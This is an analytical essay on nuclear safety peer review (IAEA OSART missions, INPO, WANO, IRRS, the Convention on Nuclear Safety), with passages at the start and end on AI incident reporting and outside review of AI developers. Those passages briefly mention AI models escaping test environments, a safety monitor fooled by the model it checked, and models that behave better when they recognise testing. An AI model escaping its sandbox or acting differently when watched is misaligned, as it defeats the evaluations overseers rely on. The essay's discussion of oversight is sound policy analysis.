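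The number of reports is less of a problem for Wei and Heim's approach. People have filed two million aviation reports since 1975, more than 40,000 a year, so an agency with enough staff can handle tens of thousands annually. But a person judged each of those events worth describing, while software flags most AI events. Developers would first have to group the AI events by cause. Ten thousand escapes through the same flaw in a test environment need one good report that includes the count. Similarly, the NRC wants an account of why a relay design failed, not a separate form for every motor that stopped.

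Somebody also has to decide which events people should read about. Anthropic has said that its monitors flagged 100,000 transcripts a week in August and passed about 50 of them a week to human reviewers, according to an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that is reproduced in nuclear-news' *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). A regulator could read that many, about 2,600 a year, but it would then depend on the company's filter, and one of Anthropic's new monitors accepted the same false argument as the model it was checking.

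A regulator could test the filter by reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts, but the sample would have to be large. If it read 300 and found nothing serious, it could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 per cent of the rest were serious, which could still mean almost 1,000 a week. To lower that limit to ten a week, it would have to read about 30,000 and again find nothing serious. A small agency could do this only with its own AI monitors, preferably built differently from the developer's.

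## OSART missions: how an operating plant is reviewed

A plant with vague procedures and careless habits may run for years without a reportable event, and its managers may have stopped noticing the problems. Peer review, in which people who do similar work elsewhere examine how an organisation operates, can find such weaknesses before they cause a reportable event. The IAEA's peer review for operating plants is the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission. A dozen or more nuclear specialists from several countries spend about two and a half weeks at a plant, compare what they see with the IAEA's safety standards and advise the operator on improvements. A smaller team returns a year or more later to check on progress.

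The IAEA created the OSART programme in 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. In autumn 2026 another team visited the same site to review a newer reactor (World Nuclear News, *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2*, 2026).

### Before the team arrives

An operator that wants a mission asks its national regulator or another government body to request one. The timetable below comes mainly from the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022). The process takes two and a half to three and a half years from request to follow-up.

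| When | Step |
|---|---|
| 18–24 months before the mission | The government or regulator sends a request to the IAEA |
| 12–18 months before | The IAEA's team leader and deputy hold a preparatory meeting at the plant |
| 3–9 months before | The team leader recruits the reviewers |
| At least 1 month before | The plant sends the reviewers an information package |
| Mission | The team works at the plant and presents its findings at an exit meeting |
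| Within about 3 months after | The IAEA sends the final report to the government |
| 90 days after that | The IAEA lifts restrictions on the report unless the country objects |
| 12–18 months after the mission | A smaller team returns for 4 or 5 days |

According to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, the host plant, its parent company or the regulator must formally commit to financing the review, though the agency has a fund that can help eligible countries.

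At the preparatory meeting, which lasts about three days, the plant and the IAEA agree on what the team will review. The two IAEA leaders also teach the plant's staff to observe work and write up findings the way the reviewers will. Plant staff can also join a mission at another plant as observers.

The plant then reviews itself using the same method. For each part of the review, it describes how it meets the IAEA's expectations, where it falls short and what it is doing about each gap. It can declare a gap as a "self-identified issue". If the reviewers agree that the gap is real and the plan to fix it is reasonable, they record it as such and credit the plant for finding it. This gives managers a reason to disclose problems they might otherwise hope the reviewers will miss.

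The advance information package, written in English, covers the plant's organisation, operating practices, performance indicators and recent events. It usually includes the self-assessment. Reviewers study it before they travel because they have little time for background reading at the plant.

The team leader and deputy are always IAEA staff. They bring up to 16 reviewers, most of whom work at other nuclear plants, and some of whom come from regulators or technical support organisations. A reviewer should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field and five years as a supervisor or manager in the area under review. Nobody from the host country or with a conflict of interest may serve on the team. Up to three observers, mostly from plants expecting their own mission, can also take part and bring ideas back to their own organisations.

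### Two and a half weeks on site

A standard mission covers ten areas: leadership and management for safety, training and qualification, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from operating experience, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency preparedness, and accident management. Four more are available for particular plants: long-term operation, commissioning, the transition to decommissioning, and the use of probabilistic safety assessment, a method of estimating the chances of an accident.

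The mission opens with a meeting of senior managers, regulators and reviewers, followed by a tour of the plant. Each reviewer then works with a counterpart, a plant employee responsible for the same area. At about four each afternoon, the two go through the facts the reviewer has collected and try to agree on them. At five, the whole team meets to compare notes. One senior employee, the "host plant peer", attends these meetings to correct misunderstandings and direct reviewers to people who can answer their questions. The team leader also briefs the plant manager daily, so the exit meeting should contain few surprises.

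Reviewers use three kinds of evidence. Documents show what managers want to happen, interviews show what staff understand, and direct observation shows what people do. The IAEA gives priority to observation, and watching work in the field generally takes more than half of the review time, according to its 2022 brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. The guidelines advise reviewers to choose jobs that matter for safety, are complicated enough to need a written procedure and involve several departments. For example, a test of an emergency pump may involve control-room staff, field operators and maintenance workers, so a reviewer can see how well they communicate.

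Observers do not interrupt the work unless they see an immediate danger to people or equipment. They also leave out names, because they treat what one worker does as evidence of how the organisation trains and supervises people.

Everyone at the plant knows when the team is coming, which gives managers time to tidy up and remind people of the rules. The IAEA asks the plant to keep to its normal work schedule, but it cannot stop staff from being more careful than usual. Good behaviour during a mission is therefore much weaker evidence of the plant's usual habits than bad behaviour is.

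The counterpart helps to arrange interviews, and according to the guidelines, staff may be cautious in them because they are not anonymous to the interviewer. Reviewers are supposed to explain that they want to understand programmes and practices, not to collect personal opinions or complaints. This keeps the conversation on facts that the plant can check, but it also makes a mission a poor way to hear from an employee who thinks a manager is hiding something.

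### How facts become an issue

By the first weekend each reviewer has pages of notes, many of them about small things such as a missing label or a late training course. The team groups similar facts and looks for the general weakness behind them, which the IAEA calls the "fundamental overall problem". An issue has four parts: a sentence describing this problem, the supporting facts, a sentence on how the problem could affect safety, and advice to the plant. The advice restates the problem as a result to achieve, and the plant chooses how to achieve it. For example, if staff do not control temporary changes to equipment properly, the advice is that the plant should control them properly.

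Each issue a reviewer writes up must refer to specific paragraphs of the IAEA's safety standards, and the plant's counterpart should have agreed on the facts. At least one fact must concern actual performance, since a gap in the paperwork alone might have no effect on the work. The whole team must then accept the issue. These rules make it hard for a plant to dismiss a finding as one visitor's opinion. Agreeing on facts with the people under review could also soften the findings, but under their code of conduct, reviewers should not back down when a counterpart becomes inappropriately defensive.

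The team gives two kinds of advice. It makes a *recommendation*, worded as what the plant "should" do, when the plant does not adequately meet the safety standards. It makes a *suggestion*, worded as what the plant "should consider", for an improvement not directly related to such a gap. The team can also record a *good practice*, which is a proven programme, activity or piece of equipment that is markedly better than what reviewers have seen elsewhere. It must be new, useful and suitable for other plants to copy. At Shin Kori 2, for example, the team praised a virtual training system in which control-room and field operators practise realistic scenarios together.

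Comparing the number of recommendations across decades would be unwise, partly because the definition of a recommendation has changed. In 2014 a team could base one on proven international practice as well as on IAEA safety standards, but under the 2022 guidelines it can use only the standards.

### One finding at Borssele

Borssele, on the Dutch coast, has a single reactor that started operating in 1973. Reviewers from ten countries and the IAEA visited from 1 to 18 September 2014, on the 178th OSART mission. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ — Borssele* contains their 22 recommendations and 8 suggestions, EPZ's response as the plant's operator, and the results of the follow-up.

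One recommendation concerned the plant's human performance programme, a set of habits meant to reduce mistakes. For instance, workers hold a briefing before a job and use three-way communication, in which the listener repeats an instruction and the speaker confirms it. The interim plant manager approved a plan for the programme in May 2013. Sixteen months later, the reviewers found that the plant had postponed about half of the planned actions and had no way to measure whether the rest worked.

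By comparing the three kinds of evidence, the team learned other facts that a review of documents alone would have missed. A booklet for staff required three-way communication during every step-by-step procedure, but operators said in an interview that they had to use it only in a real emergency or when there was a misunderstanding, such as one caused by noise. Training records described operators' use of the error-prevention methods in the control-room simulator as very good, but the team saw something different when it watched operators during a real test of safety systems.

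The plant's own figures supported this. It had attributed 77 of the 79 events it analysed in 2013 to human factors. In one event, rated Level 1 on INES, a short circuit during an electrical measurement forced the reactor into cold shutdown. One cause was a briefing in which nobody discussed what could go wrong.

The reviewers concluded that the plant had no effective programme in place, which might make mistakes more likely. They recommended that the plant introduce one, give it enough resources and keep improving it. They did not prescribe a number of staff or a particular kind of training.

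EPZ traced the problem to managers never having made clear that they wanted a programme for the whole company. Separate initiatives had developed instead, and together they were too complicated to manage. In January 2017 EPZ appointed a full-time coordinator, and in April its managers approved a three-year programme. The company also built a simulator where staff could practise ordinary plant work. By the time the follow-up team came in November 2017, 186 of about 400 employees had trained on it. The team observed a training session, checked how managers monitored the programme and marked the issue as resolved.

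The best evidence for a change in results was a fall in events involving human performance, from 30 in the second quarter of 2017 to 7 in the third. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and their average of 18.5 is close to the 2013 average of about 19 a quarter (77 events over the year). The plant may have counted events differently in the two years, and a maintenance outage in one of the 2017 quarters could explain much of the fall. The follow-up therefore shows convincingly that EPZ had built the programme, but gives much weaker evidence that its staff were making fewer mistakes.

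### What a mission leaves out

Reviewers on a mission assume that the plant meets its country's legal requirements, and checking this remains the regulator's job. They cannot order a repair or a shutdown, and the operator can reject their advice. The Borssele report describes the implementation of recommendations as "entirely discretionary".

The IAEA does not evaluate a plant's overall safety or rank it against others, and it describes a mission as a snapshot of a plant that keeps changing. Its press statements can easily give a different impression. The 2014 team found Borssele's managers committed to improving safety. The IAEA again found the operator committed to safety after a new mission in 2023, and the IAEA (2025) repeated the point after the follow-up to that mission. The team at Shin Kori 2 said much the same of the staff there. Because this praise is so common, it gives readers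 little information about a particular plant. The 2014 Borssele report included both the praise and a finding that people throughout the organisation did not recognise leadership for safety, so the list of recommendations is a better guide to a plant's problems.

Security is also outside the scope, so reviewers do not assess guards, fences or protection against sabotage. They do look at places where safety and security can conflict, such as a locked door on an escape route, and tell senior managers about any problem they notice.

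A standard mission concentrates on how people run the plant and does not repeat the designers' calculations. A team could find excellent training and maintenance at a coastal plant without recalculating the highest wave the plant might face. The IAEA once offered a separate mission type that covered both design and operations.

Finally, the public may not see the full results. The IAEA posts good practices on its website immediately after a mission, but it publishes the problems only if the country does not object within the 90 days. Many hosts publish the full report, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission*. The IAEA also keeps a database of results from the unrestricted reports since 1991, which it shares on request with people in the nuclear industry.

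### Four decades of missions

By May 2022 the IAEA had conducted 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries. It no longer seems to publish a running total, but it numbers its missions. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to the Borssele* (2025) lists the January 2023 mission as number 216. The number had risen by 38 since the Borssele mission of September 2014, or between four and five missions a year. At that pace, the total would have reached the 230s by the end of 2026.

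Countries use the programme unevenly. By May 2022, France had hosted 34 missions, Ukraine 14, China 13 and India 1. The United States, which has the most reactors, had hosted 9. It relies mainly on reviews by its own industry body, INPO.

Follow-up visits became standard in 1989. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reported the IAEA's analysis of 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018. Operators had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, more than 95 per cent of the issues. Across 93 follow-ups from 2001 to 2018, the figure was more than 97 per cent.

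These figures show that operators respond to the advice. That is an achievement for a programme without legal powers, because some recommendations require new staff, new equipment or a different way of managing people. The IAEA also presents the figures as evidence of how effective the missions are, but they are much weaker evidence of that.

The plants in the sample volunteered for review. An operator that asks for advice, pays for it and picks a convenient date probably intends to act on it. It also knows from the start that reviewers, often including some who wrote the original list, will return with the same list. An operator that resents outside criticism can avoid review by never asking for a mission, which keeps it out of the statistics.

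"Satisfactory progress" is also a generous category. It can include an issue for which the plant has found the cause, set aside money and started work, as long as the team is confident of a solution within a reasonable time. At the time of the Borssele mission, a team could even count a suggestion as "resolved" if the plant had considered it thoroughly and rejected it for acceptable reasons. Every issue has the same weight in the percentage, whether it concerns equipment labels or instructions for handling a melting core.

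Severe accidents are too rare to show whether the programme works. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a severe accident once in 5,000 years of operation. The 119 plants that had hosted missions by 2022 would together operate for about 1,190 years in the decade after a mission. Even if the missions had no effect, the expected number of accidents would be about 0.24, with a 79 per cent chance of none. A decade without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the reviews worked.

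More frequent events would make a better test. Researchers could compare unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation doses or repeated equipment failures before and after a mission, using plants that had not yet had one as a comparison group. The results could still mislead, because an operator might request a mission just after a bad year, when its results would probably have improved anyway, or wait until new managers had already started to improve the plant.

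### A follow-up that took 38 months

EPZ, Borssele's operator, agreed with the IAEA and the Dutch regulator to split the follow-up on the 30 issues into two stages instead of covering them all at the usual time. The first stage, in December 2016, assessed the 19 issues in technical and operational areas. The second, in November 2017, assessed the 11 issues on management, corporate functions and safety culture, which the 2014 team had examined in a separate assessment.

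| Issues | December 2016, after 26 months | November 2017, after 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| 19 technical and operational | 14 resolved, 5 progressing satisfactorily | 18 resolved, 1 progressing satisfactorily |
| 11 on management, corporate functions and safety culture | Not yet due for a verdict | 11 resolved |

The technical issues had already scored 100 per cent in December 2016 on the measure behind the 95 per cent figure, although the plant had not finished work on five of them. By the end, 29 of the 30 issues were resolved.

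The human performance finding shows how much the date of the follow-up visit mattered. If the team had returned after 18 months, in March 2016, it would have found no full-time coordinator and no approved programme, and would probably have had to record insufficient progress. Most of the change that persuaded the reviewers in November 2017 had happened in the previous eleven months.

There are good reasons to allow more time. A plant can replace its labels within a year, but changing how managers lead and how staff talk to each other takes longer. EPZ was also dealing with a ten-yearly safety review, improvements required after Fukushima and a change of chief executive. A verdict in early 2016 might have favoured a quickly produced booklet over a lasting programme. But a staged follow-up also lets the host delay judgement on its most difficult problems. The 2022 guidelines reserve the two-stage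 procedure for exceptional cases in which a plant has only just started to act and the team cannot yet judge the result. They also recommend another visit about a year later if a large share of the issues show insufficient progress.

The one unfinished issue in 2017 concerned the plant's guidelines for severe accidents, which belong to the fourth level of defence in depth. In December 2016 the plant had expected to have new guidelines in use within a year. By November 2017 it expected to finish revising and testing them by the middle of 2018, almost four years after the mission. The plant had made other improvements in the meantime, including connections for mobile emergency equipment, but a summary of "29 out of 30" omits the fact that the remaining issue concerned severe accidents.

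It is also hard to know how much of the improvement the mission caused. During the same three years EPZ reorganised its management and had help from WANO, and later post-Fukushima safety reviews would have led to some of the new accident procedures anyway. EPZ credited the 2014 team with helping it find areas for improvement. The list of 30 issues probably gave managers a common agenda and a deadline, even for problems they already knew about.

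A further mission in early 2023 provides a rare check on whether the improvements lasted. In 2014 the reviewers made a suggestion about how workers handled chemicals. The follow-up team marked it as resolved in 2016, and the 2017 team noted a continuing positive trend. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses operational safety at Dutch reactor*, the 2023 team again called for better identification, labelling, storage and use of chemicals. That team may have applied stricter standards or found different faults, so the old problem had not necessarily returned. Even so, an issue marked as resolved can need attention again within seven years.

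The Dutch regulator, ANVS, said in 2023 that it would monitor EPZ's response to the new recommendations and compare the IAEA's report with its own findings. It also planned to invite the IAEA back within two years. The team returned in May 2025, 27 months after the mission.

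## Peer review by industry and among regulators

OSART missions are optional, but American utilities have far less choice about review by their own industry, and companies that join WANO have to accept its reviewers. Governments also question each other's national safety reports and send experts to examine each other's regulators.

| Review | Who reviews | Who pays | Who may read the result | What happens if the host ignores it |
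|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSART, of a plant | IAEA staff and specialists from other countries | Usually the host | The public, unless the country objects | An unfavourable follow-up report, if the host invites the team back |
| INPO, of a US plant | INPO staff and employees of other plants | Members, through their dues | The operator, and NRC staff at the plant; other chief executives learn the rating | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, and in the last resort loss of membership |
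| WANO, of a plant | WANO staff and employees of other operators | Members, through their fees | The operator; other members receive some results | Pressure from WANO and its members |
| IRRS, of a regulator | Senior regulators from other countries and IAEA staff | Usually the host government | The public, if the country agrees | An unfavourable follow-up report, if the country asks for one |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, of a country | The other member governments | Each government pays for its own delegation | The public can read most national reports, but the debates are confidential | More questions at the next meeting |

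### INPO's evaluations

American utilities set up INPO in Atlanta in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident had called on them to set and police their own standards of excellence. In a report to other governments, the NRC called the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but have also given it authority to press each of them to change.

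About every two years, a team of around 20 people, including INPO staff and experienced employees of other plants, spends two weeks at each plant. Like an OSART team, they watch people work and interview managers, but they judge the plant by the industry's own standards of excellence. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, considers the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (quoted in Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

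INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak openly. The NRC's inspectors may read them at the plant, but the public may not, even people who live near a plant with a poor rating. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on events at plants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public.

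The ratings work mainly through chief executives. The executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who ran a utility with both nuclear and coal plants, said he always knew what was happening at its two reactors in Michigan but knew less about its coal units in Ohio.

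Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's standards in deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account, so a bad evaluation can cost a company money even if the NRC finds no violation. The law doesn't require utilities to join INPO, but every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and the blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

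### Why competitors police one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the best-known explanation of why peer review by industry works. After Three Mile Island, utilities realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public, Congress and investors against all of them. Even a well-run company could lose its reactors because of a badly run one, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. They were also directly linked financially, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all large reactors share the cost of damage from an accident at any one of them once it exceeds the plant's own insurance.

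Even when companies share an interest, each would still prefer the others to pay for the improvements. Rees argued that INPO overcame this through what he called communitarian regulation, which gave the industry common standards and made executives answer to their peers for meeting them. At one annual meeting, Rees reported, INPO's president showed the chief executives the latest evaluation results for each utility by name. An executive who might have argued with a government inspector found it much harder to explain a bad result to people who ran the same kind of plant and had fixed the same problems.

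Rees did not think that INPO could do this alone. He described the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, whose power to punish made companies readier to listen to their peers. At the Peach Bottom plant, for example, INPO had criticised management for years, but Philadelphia Electric changed little until the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because staff had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a blunt letter blaming its top management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

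If Rees was right, a weaker regulator would also weaken INPO. This matters in 2026 because the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and Nieh has justified many of its plans by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture. New companies have also been slow to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for large plants. An accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt the established utilities too, but they cannot make a start-up answer to them until it needs their insurance, staff or customers.

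A shared fate can also give companies a reason to resist regulation together. Japanese utilities had as much to lose from one another's accidents as American ones did. Yet Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima found they had lobbied through their federation to avoid, weaken or postpone measures that might have interrupted their plants' operation. The utilities faced the certain expense of upgrades to prevent an accident that seemed remote. Rees's argument therefore also depends on companies fearing the next accident more than the cost of preventing it.

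### WANO before and after Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended industry peer review to the rest of the world after Chernobyl. Its main office is in London, and its regional centres organise the reviews. WANO has no single regulator to back it up, and its members work under national authorities that range from strict to weak.

Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member of WANO when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. WANO's reviews then focused on how people ran a plant and covered little of its design or its preparations for a severe accident. Later that year, WANO's members agreed to widen the reviews to cover emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and some aspects of design. They also agreed that WANO would review each plant every four years instead of every six, check progress about two years after each review, and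 examine companies' head offices as well as their plants.

WANO reviews new reactors before they start, as its *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes. The review team usually arrives one or two months before workers load the first fuel, and watches a control-room crew on a simulator. It reports gaps in the plant's readiness as "areas for improvement". Before the first chain reaction, the operator should correct any gap that clearly threatens nuclear safety. WANO may narrow its review if the IAEA has recently reviewed the same plant.

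A national regulator sees WANO's findings only if the operator chooses to share them, as far as the operator's membership obligations allow. The regulator may therefore not know that WANO has found a serious weakness at a plant it supervises.

### Reviewing the regulator

The IAEA created the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 to review nuclear regulators. Senior regulators from other countries compare the host's laws, staffing, licensing and inspections with the IAEA's safety standards. As with OSART, the host assesses itself first, and the team then interviews officials, reads documents and watches inspectors at work. A follow-up mission should come two to four years later, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. In 2024 an IRRS team reviewed the regulator that oversees the IAEA's own laboratories and suggested that the IAEA consider rating events there on INES,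 according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

South Korea had its second mission from 11 to 22 November 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"* reports that the 21 experts, from 14 countries, judged the regulator independent and the country's level of nuclear safety high. They recommended that the government combine its safety policy, which had been spread over several documents since 1994, into one. They also wanted the law to make clear that a facility's operator is ultimately responsible for its safety, and they asked the regulator to write down more of its internal procedures.

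These are useful improvements to the legal and administrative framework, but they do not address whether to renew reactor licences for 20 years at a time instead of 10, a question that divided Koreans. The team leader said that the mission had not covered this and that the decision belonged to the regulator and the government.

### The 2007 mission to Japan

Ten experts from nine countries reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led them. Japan had asked them to look only at nuclear power plants and to leave out radiation protection. Less than four years later, the Fukushima accident showed that NISA was a weak regulator, so the mission is a rare test of whether peer reviewers can recognise one.

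NISA belonged to the economy ministry's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power. The minister signed the reactor licences. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's licensing work and wrote many of the technical guides. IAEA standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of organisations that promote nuclear technology.

IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) found that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, in line with the standards, and merely suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly in future. Its first formal recommendation was about the overlapping roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. But after Fukushima, many people came to believe that the reviewers had warned Japan about NISA's ties to the energy agency. The Japan Times (2011) made the 2007 advice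 sound much stronger than it was, writing that the IAEA had told Japan then, as it did again in 2011, to ensure the independence of its regulator.

The reviewers did notice several of the weaknesses that mattered later:

- Many NISA officials moved to another post every two or three years, often elsewhere in the ministry, which made it hard to build up expertise. The team suggested a different pattern of rotation, especially for senior managers.
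- Events at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan. The team recommended that NISA use its inspections to make sure that operators learned from them.
- Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those its designers had planned for, because it considered prevention sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them.

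The suggestion on severe accidents was the most relevant to the 2011 accident, and it was worded as encouragement to continue existing work. The team gave high priority to five matters, which included neither severe accidents nor independence. One of the five was NISA's relationship with the industry. The reviewers had the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them, and they wanted more mutual understanding and trust. The parliamentary inquiry later concluded almost the opposite, that the industry had captured its regulator.

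Japan did little with the advice before the accident. The IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* found that "no effective action was taken" on severe accidents. NISA had also not got its new management system working effectively. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan noted after the accident that the government had still not asked for a follow-up mission. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had already criticised the inspection system and that Japan had never acted.

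Overwork was part of the reason. According to the Government of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, the inquiry appointed by the cabinet found that NISA had spent its ten years responding to one incident after another. NISA also had to deal with gas explosions and other industrial accidents. A group studying the use of risk estimates in regulation stopped work from November 2006 to September 2010 while NISA checked power companies for falsified records. After an earthquake damaged the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007, NISA gave priority to the strength of buildings and left tsunamis for the final stage of its seismic review, which it had not finished by March 2011.

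An IAEA team that visited Japan after the accident found another missed opportunity. In 2002 Tokyo Electric had raised its estimate of the highest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 5.7 metres. NISA did not review the new figure because the company had produced it voluntarily. Even the higher estimate was far too low, but a near doubling should have prompted the regulator to ask how certain the estimate was.

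The inquiries disagreed about whether NISA was independent. In 2015 the IAEA reversed the judgement of its 2007 team and wrote that NISA had lacked the necessary independence in law. The Government of Japan's inquiry criticised NISA's dependence on the ministry for staff, but considered the agency's independence "practically ensured" because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the same inquiry found that the commission was also too busy for long-term questions, and a second check adds little if both bodies neglect the same subject.

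Acting on the 2007 advice might have left Fukushima better prepared for a total loss of power, but it would not have given Japan an independent regulator, because the reviewers did not ask for one. They had six days, and much of their material came from the agency under review. They also gave weight to a law that required the minister to put safety before promoting nuclear power. A reviewer can easily confirm that such a law exists, but can find out whether a minister obeys it only by studying cases in which safety was expensive.

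Japan's new regulator hosted a mission in January 2016. The team found that the regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence (IAEA, 2016). This time Japan invited the reviewers back for a follow-up four years later. Another full mission took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

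### Governments questioning governments

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, makes a form of peer review compulsory for more than 90 countries. About every three years, each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, including the duty to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The other governments read the report and send written questions. They then meet in Vienna, where each delegation presents its report to a group of countries and answers questions. The group agrees on the challenges each country should address, and the country must report its progress at the next meeting.

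The United States wrote its latest report, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, for the April 2026 meeting. It has chapters on each relevant article and a part in which INPO describes the industry's own work, so other governments can question American officials about both the regulator and the industry's reviews.

The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Delegates depend largely on what a government chooses to write about itself, and a weak regulator may not recognise its own weaknesses. For example, the IAEA later pointed out that Japan had mentioned NISA's management system in its report for the 2011 meeting without explaining whether NISA had put it into practice. An IRRS team can at least visit the regulator and ask to see the system in use.

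Governments have also resisted stricter duties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention so that countries would have to bring older plants closer to modern standards. The United States and others opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. Countries now also report on those principles in the review process, which gives the voluntary commitment some practical effect.

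### Does peer review make plants safer?

American plants have improved since INPO began. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90 per cent. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now does so less than once a year, so its safety systems have to work less often.

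INPO's supporters often cite this record. Camacho also reports a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on American plants and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is evidence of a plausible mechanism, but the model can separate INPO's influence from other causes only if its assumptions about those causes are right.

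American plants also became safer for many other reasons. Three Mile Island led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The NRC ordered changes to control rooms, instruments, training and emergency procedures while INPO was starting its evaluations. Operators replaced unreliable equipment, and new plants got over their early faults. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), an economic study, suggests that plants became safer when the industry lost its favourable treatment by regulators and politicians. Even people with a reason to praise peer review also credit other causes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC and the use of risk estimates alongside INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy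 for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities.

Ownership mattered too. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of America's reactors to companies that competed in open electricity markets. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared these reactors with the rest and found that the sales and later mergers were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance. The increase came mainly from fewer and shorter outages. INPO reviewed both groups, so its reviews alone cannot explain the difference.

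The absence of another Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. American commercial reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so when that accident happened, and they have since run for roughly 4,700 more without another core melting. If the risk per year of operation had never changed, the chance of the second wait being at least this many times as long as the first would be 500 ÷ (500 + 4,700), or about 10 per cent. An improvement is therefore likely but not certain, and the calculation does not identify its cause.

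Every American utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare its members' plants with plants outside it. Such a comparison was possible for a different kind of self-regulation in the chemical industry. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies in Responsible Care, an industry programme for safety and the environment, with companies outside it. The programme then had no independent inspections or penalties, and its members improved their record on toxic emissions more slowly than the others did. The result supports Rees's view that companies need some outside pressure, but the study did not test INPO's kind of peer review.

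Research on the regulator's side is also thin. *Testing the NRC* (2019), a post on the social science blog *Understanding Society*, reports that its author had looked for work on how well the NRC regulates and had not yet found a full-length study of the agency.

INPO and WANO could run a much better test with their own records by comparing plants that just missed a better rating with plants that just achieved it. These plants should be similar in most respects, so if those with the worse rating then had fewer equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns, pressure from the rating would be the likely reason. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because the ratings are confidential.

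## Outside review of AI developers

Outsiders can examine an AI developer in three ways. They can test a model, for instance by asking it hundreds of questions about making pathogens and scoring the answers. They can audit the company by assessing its systems or practices against stated criteria, such as its own published release policy. Or people who do the same work elsewhere can visit and watch the staff work, as OSART and INPO teams do at nuclear plants.

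Frontier developers get a lot of testing and a little auditing, but almost no peer review. They came closest to it in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The tests covered only the models, so neither company saw how the other trained its staff, responded to alarms or decided that a model was ready for release.

### What testing can establish

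The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give some of the reasons in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's score significantly, and nobody can list every situation in which a model might do harm. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

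Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti. He argues that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would first decide what result would convince a policymaker, then design a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Such a trial would be far more persuasive than a quiz, but slower and more expensive. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw the ability out of the model.

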